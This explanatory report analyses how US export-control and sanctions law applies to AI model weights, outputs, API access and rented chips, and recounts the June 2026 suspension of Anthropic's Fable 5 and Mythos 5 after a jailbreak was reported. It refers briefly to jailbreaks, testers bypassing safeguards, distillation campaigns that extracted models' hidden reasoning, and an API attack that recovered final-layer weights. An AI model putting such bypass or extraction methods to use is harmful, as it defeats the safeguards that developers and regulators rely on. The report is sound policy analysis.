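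In a 2011 opinion, BIS concluded that a cloud provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, so the provider didn't need deemed export licenses for its foreign network administrators who might see the data while maintaining the service.

These opinions don't exempt cloud companies from another part of the EAR, which restricts what Americans may do even if they ship nothing. Without a license, an American company can't knowingly provide help, including services, to a foreign missile program or certain military intelligence agencies. BIS warned in May 2025 that this could apply to renting out chips to train AI models for such purposes. The opinions are also only BIS's interpretation of its regulations, which it can change. Any new interpretation would still have to fit the 2018 export control law, which defines an export as sending an item out of the country or releasing technology or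 source code to a foreign person inside it.

### What counts as a release

Under the EAR, the two main ways to release technology or source code are letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology and passing on the information in speech or writing. "Technology" here means information necessary to develop, make or use an item, such as a blueprint or a set of instructions.

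The Harvard Law Review notes that, in a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. BIS also said that potential access is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A foreign visitor who walks past a machine in a chip factory may learn nothing about how to build it. By the same reasoning, a foreign employee who could open a controlled file but never does has not received its contents.

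A deemed export is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. Lawful permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons, so a company can show them controlled technology without a deemed export license.

The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. Object code is the version of a program that a computer runs, and people can't easily read it. An American company can let a Chinese visitor in Boston use a copy of a controlled program, but may need a license to let the visitor read the program's source code. Sending the same object code to China is an ordinary export of software.

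The government controlled encryption software in the 1990s because it kept information secret, but under the 2016 rule, encrypting a file can also take it outside export controls. Sending technology or software abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted from end to end to a set standard and the sender doesn't intentionally store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. A developer could in principle keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Ireland without exporting them. The export would happen when the developer gave someone there the means to decrypt them.

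### The weights

If a foreign user of an American chatbot receives an export, that export could be the model's weights, its answers, or access to the model. The weights best fit the law's definition of an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls them the actual technology item, and the Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. A developer exports the weights if it sends the file to Brazil, and probably also if it lets a Brazilian employee work with the file in San Francisco.

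Ordinary API customers never receive a hosted model's weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that a control on them would instead affect the developer's foreign employees. In the short term, it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. Over time, it would make it hard for American developers to hire the foreign scientists they depend on.

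Not every export needs a license, either. Because the control list no longer has an entry for model weights, a developer can probably share its weights with most foreign employees without applying to BIS.

A 2024 attack on two small OpenAI models recovered some of their weights through an API, but only those in the last layer. It would therefore be hard to argue from this attack that ordinary API access reveals a model's weights.

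### The answers

When a customer uses a model remotely, its answers leave the provider's servers in a form the customer can read. Just Security argues that some answers are clearly subject to export controls, because the legal definitions depend on what the information can be used for, regardless of whether an engineer wrote it, someone photocopied it, or a model generated it.

The control list covers gravity meters, for example, and technology for developing them. An American company would need a license to e-mail detailed plans for a controlled gravity meter to a customer in China. On this theory, a chatbot company would also need one if its model produced equivalent plans for a user there.

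Many entries on the list cover only the technology "required" for an item, meaning the part that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. Most answers about gravity meters would fall outside such an entry, including general explanations of how the meters work and answers to most students' questions.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government might apply the theory to hacking, since a model's answers can contain information necessary to develop or use controlled cyberattack tools. The control list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections. But BIS excluded information that people exchange to disclose software flaws or respond to attacks. The rules would often allow a model to help a foreign programmer find and report a bug, even though the same answer might help an attacker.

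#### Published information

The obvious objection is that models learn largely from public text, and published information is outside the EAR. Just Security gives three replies:

- A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published.
- Information that counts as published under the EAR may not count as "public domain" under the State Department's stricter rules for weapons, which list particular channels such as bookstores and public libraries.
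- An individual answer goes to one person, so giving it is not publication.

The third reply doesn't help the government much. If an answer repeats a page from a textbook, the information was already published, and sending it to one person doesn't change that. The first reply matters more, because a useful plan may contain only public facts and still be new. Deciding whether it is new can require an expert to compare it with everything in print.

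#### Who exports an answer

Just Security concludes that the exporter is usually the company that developed the model and runs it, since that company decides who can use the model and its safeguards. Civil penalties for export violations don't require intent, so a developer could be liable even if a user jailbroke the model.

A developer might reply by citing BIS's 2011 opinion, under which the cloud provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, and argue that the customer wrote the prompt while the provider only ran the computers. This argument is weaker for AI than for ordinary cloud services. A customer who runs a simulation on a rented computer usually supplies the design, whereas a chatbot's user may supply one sentence and get the technical content from the model.

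The Law Reform Institute's tests of four developers' models suggest that the models can produce controlled information. The researchers didn't measure how often this happens, and they didn't build any of the equipment, so some of the answers may have been wrong. But a determined user might get more than they did, since Just Security cites research in which professional testers bypassed safeguards more than 70 percent of the time.

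#### The difficulty of complying

Experts can take hours to decide whether a technical document falls under the ITAR or the EAR. A chatbot would have to classify its answer in seconds and also determine the user's nationality and location, both of which users can lie about. The same answer might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, require one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia.

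A developer that blocks nothing risks penalties, but blocking every subject that touches a controlled item would cover much of aerospace, electronics and manufacturing, and make the model far less useful for legitimate work. Just Security recommends that the State Department and BIS issue guidance that is strict for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible for everything else. It also recommends that officials consider whether foreign models can already give the same answers, since restricting American models achieves little if a Chinese one is just as helpful.

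Deemed exports are easier to manage inside a developer's own offices, because the developer knows who the users are. Foreign employees may use unreleased models that are more capable than the public ones and have fewer safeguards, so an answer containing controlled information could be a deemed export. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense companies already use. Under such a plan, the developer would screen employees, log their use of internal models and train them in the export rules.

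This theory supports a ban on giving particular answers to particular people, but it is much less suited to a ban on a whole model. The Harvard Law Review objects that the June 2026 letter named Anthropic's models rather than any category of answers, and didn't identify the controlled items that the models' answers might help someone develop. Answers that a model has not yet written are also only potentially available, and BIS has treated potential access as falling short of a release.

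Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could defend a blanket ban only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough to stop the dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they were good enough. The Law Reform Institute's results would also make it hard to apply this argument to only one company, since models from all four developers gave answers that probably fall under the rules.

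### Access itself

The last possibility is that a company exports its model simply by letting foreigners use it, whatever they ask. The Harvard Law Review calls this "a considerable stretch", because an API customer doesn't see the weights, the architecture or the source code. It argues that if access is not a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign nationals inside the United States. Rozenshtein is also doubtful, noting that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software as a service. He called the order's legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

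In the letter, Commerce cited a section of the EAR on military intelligence uses by specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It also cited a section of the 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Both provisions can help BIS require a license for an export, but neither establishes that using a hosted model is an export. The EAR section also fits poorly with an order covering all foreign nationals, including citizens of close allies.

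The *Harvard Law Review* expects Commerce to argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a release. It replies that people can also work backwards from object code to source code, although the process is slow and difficult. The EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the chance of distillation shouldn't make API access a release.

The comparison with object code only works for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. For a user in Shanghai, Anthropic's better argument is that it sends only the model's answers abroad, not the model itself. Even someone who trains another model on those answers is imitating the technology without seeing it.

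Commerce's best evidence that remote use can be an export would be the campaigns in which Chinese developers got American models to write out their hidden reasoning. The Chinese developers actually received information that the American companies were trying to keep secret, rather than just having potential access to it. That might justify action against the companies behind the campaigns, but it hardly shows that a French student who asks for help with an essay has received an export of the model.

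Anthropic might also argue that the EAR don't cover its models because the public can use them. The *Harvard Law Review* considers this plausible, since the EAR exclude software that has been widely disseminated. But the rule on published software is mainly about software that people can obtain, so the argument seems weak for a closed model, which millions of people may have used without getting a copy.

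### Sanctions law and remote services

Other laws cover services more directly. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces economic sanctions, mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That law lets the president restrict transactions and dealings in foreign-owned property, so OFAC doesn't need to show that anyone exported an item. OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services.

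An AI company can therefore break sanctions by selling API access to the wrong customer, even if the sale is not an export under the EAR. But the Berman Amendment stops the president from using the emergency powers law to restrict "informational materials", a category that includes books, films and news. The EAR have no such limit. A company that sued over the June order argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

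The *Harvard Law Review* doubts that Commerce can borrow OFAC's broader approach, because Commerce's export controls rest on a different law with its own definition of an export. It also considers an executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology. That order was designed for imports, such as foreign network equipment, and relies on officials identifying particular foreign adversaries, so it would be an awkward basis for stopping all foreigners from using an American product.

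### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle the question by giving BIS explicit power over remote use. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities the Commerce Department can control under the 2018 law. The bill essentially defines remote access as a foreign person using a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, to reach an item under US export jurisdiction that is physically somewhere else.

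Both rented computing and API access seem to fit that description. A company in Beijing that rents chips in Malaysia accesses them through a network. A company that sends prompts to an American model accesses the weights in a looser sense, since it can run them but can't read or copy them.

The bill would give BIS the power to regulate remote access, but BIS would still have to decide when to use it. To regulate API access, BIS would need to identify a controlled item, and model weights no longer have their own entry on the control list. BIS could write a new entry or send letters to individual developers. Under the bill, the government would no longer have to argue that answering a prompt releases the model.

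Rozenshtein treats the House vote as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass the bill. The vote is reasonable but limited evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and one chamber's vote in 2026 can't settle what Congress meant in 2018. The bill had not become law when Rozenshtein wrote in June.

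### How BIS restricted rented chips

Since November 17, 2023, companies have needed a license to send advanced chips to a subsidiary of a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the subsidiary is. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that this requirement was still in force, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports. But a Chinese company's branch in Singapore could avoid the license requirement by renting the same chips from a data center that someone else owned.

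The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already attached a condition on remote use to some chip sales. In January 2026 it began reviewing license applications case by case for certain chips going to China, such as Nvidia's H200. Applicants had to show that the recipient would screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips. Without that condition, a permitted buyer could have rented the chips to someone who would not have gotten a license.

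The rule of November 19, 2026 extends this approach to data centers around the world. BIS issued it but credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing it. The rule requires a license for the chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or another listed place, but it doesn't declare remote use an export. BIS decides each license application case by case.

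The rule can also apply to a data center after it has received the chips. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve Japanese carmakers, and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. The chips don't move, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Japan. Morrison Foerster explains that the operator would need a license even if another company had originally imported the chips.

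The data center can't avoid this by putting American chips into foreign-made servers, because BIS did not allow the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content. Operators also have to investigate their customers and their customers' indirect owners, since a company registered in Singapore may have a parent in Shenzhen.

Wiley concludes that BIS has materially narrowed its old position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it. Renting out a chip still doesn't count as exporting it, but a data center now needs permission to have or use the chip for that purpose. For a Chinese customer, this may have the same effect as treating the rental as an export.

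### How much computing power the limit allows

A standard H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,824. A group of 758 has a total TPP of 11,994,592, just under the limit, and adding one more chip raises the total to 12,010,416, just over it.

The limit of 758 H100s makes it hard for a customer to train a leading model from scratch, but still allows them to run one or improve an existing one. The chips could hold 58 copies of a model with a trillion one-byte weights, at 13 chips per copy. They could also complete the training in the earlier distillation example, which takes 650,000 chip-hours, in about 36 days. But at 40 percent of their top speed, they would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the January 2025 rule used to identify the most advanced models.

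The limit applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance work and replicate data as a single whole. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Tokyo and another 500 in Osaka, it has 7,912,000 TPP in each city. Each amount is below the limit if the data centers are separate, but the combined total is well above it if they are linked.

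A customer might try to stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected operators. That would work well for answering customers' questions, because each copy of a model can run independently, but less well for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Connecting the sites for training could also make them count as linked. Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on how BIS adds up computing power before the January 19, 2027 deadline.

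The table shows what the rules would require for a Chinese AI company, assuming it is the data center's only customer from a listed place.

| What the Chinese company wants | Is a license needed? |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips for its own branch in Singapore | Yes, as since November 2023 |
| 1,000 rented H100s in one Japanese data center | Yes, for whoever supplies the chips or changes their use |
| 500 rented H100s in one Japanese data center | No, under the remote-access limit |
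| 1,000 rented H100s in Virginia | Apparently not under this rule |

The last row follows from how the EAR define exports and transfers. Shipping a chip within the United States is not an export, and an in-country transfer means a change of user or use within a foreign country. BIS also described the rule as covering computing power in foreign data centers. So a Chinese company could apparently still rent from an American data center without triggering this requirement, unless the operator knew of a forbidden use or another law applied. BIS's January 2025 conditions had ruled out such a difference for API access and rented inference at approved data centers.

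### Existing customers and recommender systems

Data centers that were already supplying this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise, BIS wrote, they will "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new American chips.

BIS may have trouble taking further action against operators for conduct before the rule. The operators could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, in which BIS said that cloud computing was outside the EAR. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable". An operator that lawfully received its chips in 2024 and has rented them to the same Chinese customer ever since could argue that their use has not changed.

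BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers use to suggest products and social media companies use to choose posts. It reasoned that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception could matter a great deal to Chinese shopping and video companies, which need a lot of computing power to rank products and clips for customers abroad.

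Remote use may also be hard to police. The same chips can run a recommender system and, hours later, train a language model, and the company that owns the data center may not see what its customers are running. The company would have to rely on a contract, monitor the work, or ask enough questions to be confident that the customer was being truthful.

### Whether API sales supply computing power

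A Chinese company that buys API access doesn't control any chips, but the provider uses chips to process its requests. BIS describes the restricted activity as providing "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power, to or for a listed company. A large API contract could fit that description. BIS also said it wanted to limit the computing power available for running advanced models, as well as for training them, so the rule's purpose extends to inference.

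There are good arguments the other way. BIS presented the rule as closing a way around the restrictions on chips, and an API customer can't use the provider's chips to train a model of its own choosing. BIS also had separate opinions on hosted software, which Wiley doesn't regard as entirely overturned. In January 2025, BIS had mentioned API access by name when it set conditions for data centers abroad, so a reader might expect it to do so again before restricting something so many companies sell.

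The volume of computing would matter in either case, and a very large customer could plausibly exceed the limit. Anthropic said Alibaba was responsible for more than 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026. Suppose again that each exchange had 10,000 tokens of prompt and 2,000 of answer, and that the model used a trillion weights for every token. At two operations per weight, the exchanges would have taken about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Doing that in 92 days would take roughly 1,100 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed.

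The real number could be several times lower, because many models use only some of their weights for each token. It could also be higher, because chips often run less efficiently when generating answers. An ordinary business customer would use far less than Alibaba did. A provider with Chinese customers on Alibaba's scale would have good reason to ask BIS for advice before serving them from Japan or Malaysia. It could probably avoid this rule by serving them from the United States.

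## What happened when the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license to give any foreigner access to either model. Within hours, Anthropic turned both off for all customers worldwide. It restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

| Date in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
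|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A small group of cybersecurity partners |
| June 12, late evening | None | None |
| June 26 | None | Approved US organizations, including their foreign employees |
| July 1 | The public | Approved US organizations, with others still waiting |

### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's testing had not revealed significant concerns.

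The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that people could jailbreak Anthropic's most powerful models.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to an official, the administration then spent much of early Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at about 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they didn't describe. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

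The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic until further notice to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any country or any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In principle, Anthropic could have kept its foreign customers with a license. But it had no license that evening, the requirement applied immediately, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", as Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports.

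Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. But the requirement also covered citizens of Canada and Britain, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Many lawyers doubted that using a hosted model counts as an export, but Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of going to court.

### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

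David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account on Saturday. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass the guardrails that separated Fable 5 from the unrestricted model. Officials warned Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the administration then acted "reluctantly", according to Sacks's account in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", a phrase Rozenshtein quotes. A senior official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to a Politico report cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

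Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without any bypass. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the same rule applied to everyone.

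The two sides disagreed mainly about how much the bypass unlocked. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights, so someone who got past all of the safeguards would have had one of the best hacking models in the world, but getting past one small part of them might have provided nothing that an older model couldn't.

Anthropic later tested this by giving the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact its first statement had left out. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

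Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter that Sunday asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

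In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when Kessler was asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If Anthropic describes CAISI's view accurately, that answer is awkward for the government, because the experts Kessler cited thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly failed.

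Officials may have had other reasons. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An American criminal could use a jailbreak just as easily as a foreigner, so this suspicion would explain an order about foreigners better than the jailbreak does, but the account comes from one unnamed source.

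Earlier in the year, Anthropic had already refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. A grudge is therefore a plausible motive for the order, though the administration settled the matter in less than three weeks.

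### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The approved customers were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

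Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before Fable 5. That order makes sense if officials worried mostly about unknown users. The exemption also avoided the problem of nationality, because a Canadian engineer at an approved company could use the model while an American who worked elsewhere could not.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocked a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead.

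Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a company suing over the order.

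When Fable 5 returned to the public, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners in Project Glasswing, its program for using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems.

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic could not reliably tell who was a foreign person. The term covers everyone except US citizens, lawful permanent residents and a few protected groups such as refugees, so it includes foreign students and engineers living in the United States on temporary visas. Blocking connections from abroad would have left these people connected and cut off Americans who were traveling overseas.

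The people using business accounts were even harder to identify. A company may send all its requests through one account, and Anthropic can't see which employee typed a prompt. If the company has built its own product on the model, the person typing may be one of the company's customers.

Even a good check would have let many foreigners through. Suppose a model has 100 million users, half of them foreign, and a check identifies 99 percent of the foreigners. It would miss the other 500,000, and the letter threatened penalties for serving them. Shutting out Americans wasn't a crime, though it lost Anthropic money and goodwill.

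Anthropic has since prepared for a similar order. The international law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) noticed that the company had changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of people using AI. If companies build such systems, many Americans might keep access during another order, but they would have to hand over personal documents to do so.

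### What a provider can check

AI companies already collect some information about their customers and can ask for more, but none of it answers the question in Lutnick's letter very well.

| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | The country a connection seems to come from | Foreigners inside the United States, and anyone using an American server to hide their location |
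| Payment card | The country of the bank that issued it | Foreigners with American bank accounts, and people who don't pay |
| Company ownership | Whether a business has a foreign parent | The nationality of its staff, and owners behind a shell company |
| Identity document | Citizenship, if it is a passport, or permanent residence, if it is a green card | Forged or borrowed documents, and other people who use the account later |

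An ordinary American driver's license doesn't prove citizenship, since states also issue licenses to foreign residents. A foreign passport isn't conclusive either, because its holder may also have a green card. OpenAI has asked some API customers for government identification since 2025, but the person who verified the account may not be the one sending the prompts.

The companies' own regional bans require an easier check. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China or Russia, and in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries it doesn't serve. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, sell to the Singapore units of large Chinese companies.

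Determined users get around these bans, as the distillation campaigns showed. They connect through servers in permitted countries, buy access from resellers, or set up companies that hide the real customer. A developer can accept some failures in a ban it chose for itself, because it can close the accounts when it finds them, but the June letter gave Anthropic much less room for mistakes.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to determine which customers were foreign, verify who they were, and collect details such as their addresses and means of payment. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking.

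Commerce had not finished the rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the order behind its AI reporting requirement. Trump left in place an earlier order on identity checks, which he had signed in January 2021. The proposed rule covered services on which customers run software they choose, so it probably wouldn't have applied to a company that only answers prompts. Data centers covered by BIS's rule on rented chips have a simpler task, since they need to find out where customers and their owners are headquartered, not each user's citizenship.

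### The American-only downloads of the 1990s

Websites faced a similar problem when they offered strong encryption to Americans only. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which distributed PGP for free from 1994, asked visitors about their citizenship and had them promise not to export the program. It also checked whether the visitor's computer seemed to be in North America. The December 1996 rule required other sites to make similar address checks and give similar warnings.

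These checks relied heavily on users' honesty. A foreigner with an account on an American computer could pass the address check and then click through the warning. An American could download the program lawfully and e-mail it to a friend in Berlin. Copies of MIT's version of PGP soon appeared on European servers, where anyone could download it without answering any questions.

One mistake could therefore defeat the control permanently, even if a site had correctly turned away thousands of foreigners. The one who got through had a complete program and could give it to all the others.

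A mistake with an API customer does less damage than a mistaken export of software or model weights, because the customer never has a copy to pass on and gets answers only until the provider notices and closes the account. Anthropic cut off everyone's access to both of its models in less than five hours, which no one could have done with PGP. But the customer keeps the answers, and can use them for distillation or come back under another name.

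The government was more lenient in 1996. A site that took the required precautions was not considered to be exporting the software, even if a foreigner lied to get it, so companies could keep serving Americans. None of the published accounts of Lutnick's letter mentions a similar protection for Anthropic. If the letter had accepted an address check and a signed declaration of nationality, for example, Anthropic might have kept Fable 5 running for most Americans. Officials who feared Chinese intelligence services would presumably have found such checks too weak, because spies could give false information.

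### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, sued the government on June 23. The company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The order would have affected these developers even if Anthropic had been able to identify its foreign users perfectly.

Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stanciuc, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control law. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5.

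Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and said AI develops so quickly that it could never recover the progress it lost while the model was unavailable, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). This seems overstated, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Legion lost access, and Anthropic's other models kept working. But a small company that had just rebuilt its work around the new model could still have suffered a costly interruption.

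Legion dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the suit produced no ruling on whether Commerce had the power to issue the order. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said every company building on American AI still faced the threat of arbitrary disruption.

### GPT-5.6 and review before release

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day that Commerce exempted Anthropic's partners. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration approved a broad launch by July 8, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical analysis from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

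OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of GPT-5.6, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). No export control applied to the model, and the limit on access covered Americans as well as foreigners. Because OpenAI chose its customers before the launch, it did not have to sort many existing users by nationality.

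The request fit a framework the White House was already planning. An executive order issued on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a new model up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not authorize any mandatory license. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

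Techdirt, citing Axios, describes the framework's main steps. A developer submits its model, the government tests the model's hacking abilities against a classified set of benchmarks, and officials share the model with federal agencies and trusted companies. The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. On September 1, Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, sued for records on the framework, its legal basis and the companies taking part (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

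The Center for American Progress considers the arrangement voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. Kessler came close to agreeing in July. Asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". BIS can also use those tools quickly. Is-informed letters don't require the formal consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments that BIS holds for license applications, and BIS didn't hold one in this case.

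The think tank accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos, and it wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. After the June order, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

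### What foreign customers learned

Anthropic's foreign customers had done nothing to cause the shutdown and had no say in ending it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote that the episode raised concerns about whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI that may suddenly become unavailable. The firm advised companies to review their contracts and plan for losing a model they depend on.

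Contracts often give customers a credit for a short outage and a right to cancel after a very long one, but an 18-day suspension could fall between the two. Spencer Fane suggested that customers agree in advance with their supplier on who pays for the disruption and how quickly the supplier must move them to another model. Switching models helps only if the same order cannot also block the replacement. A German company that switches from Anthropic to OpenAI, for example, still depends on the US government to allow it access.

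The order also undercut the administration's own program to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that its willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use" showed the export strategy no longer mattered to decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Members of Congress brought up the order's effect on American competitiveness in a June 18 letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

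Foreign institutions had worried about American software before Fable 5. In May 2025, news outlets reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft e-mail account after US sanctions, though Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Like an open-weight model, openDesk can run on an organization's own servers, so the organization can keep using its copy regardless of what the US government orders.

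## What does a control on the weights achieve while the API stays open?

A control on an AI model's weights withholds the model itself from foreign customers, but they can still get its answers through an open API. How much the control matters depends on which of the two a customer wants. The table compares the encryption rules of the 1990s with a rule like the one BIS issued in January 2025.

| Foreign user | What the encryption rules denied | What a weight control denies while the API is open |
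|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | Strong encryption in the software it would normally buy | Almost nothing, as long as the service continues |
| Criminal group | Strong encryption by default, though PGP was a download away | Use without filters or records |
| Rival developer | Little, since most algorithms were public | The model itself, but not its answers |
| Military or intelligence service | Little, if it had its own cryptographers | Secrecy, and a supply that nobody else can cut off |

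The claims about criminals and armed forces rest partly on reasoning, because both have good reasons to hide how they use AI.

### An ordinary business

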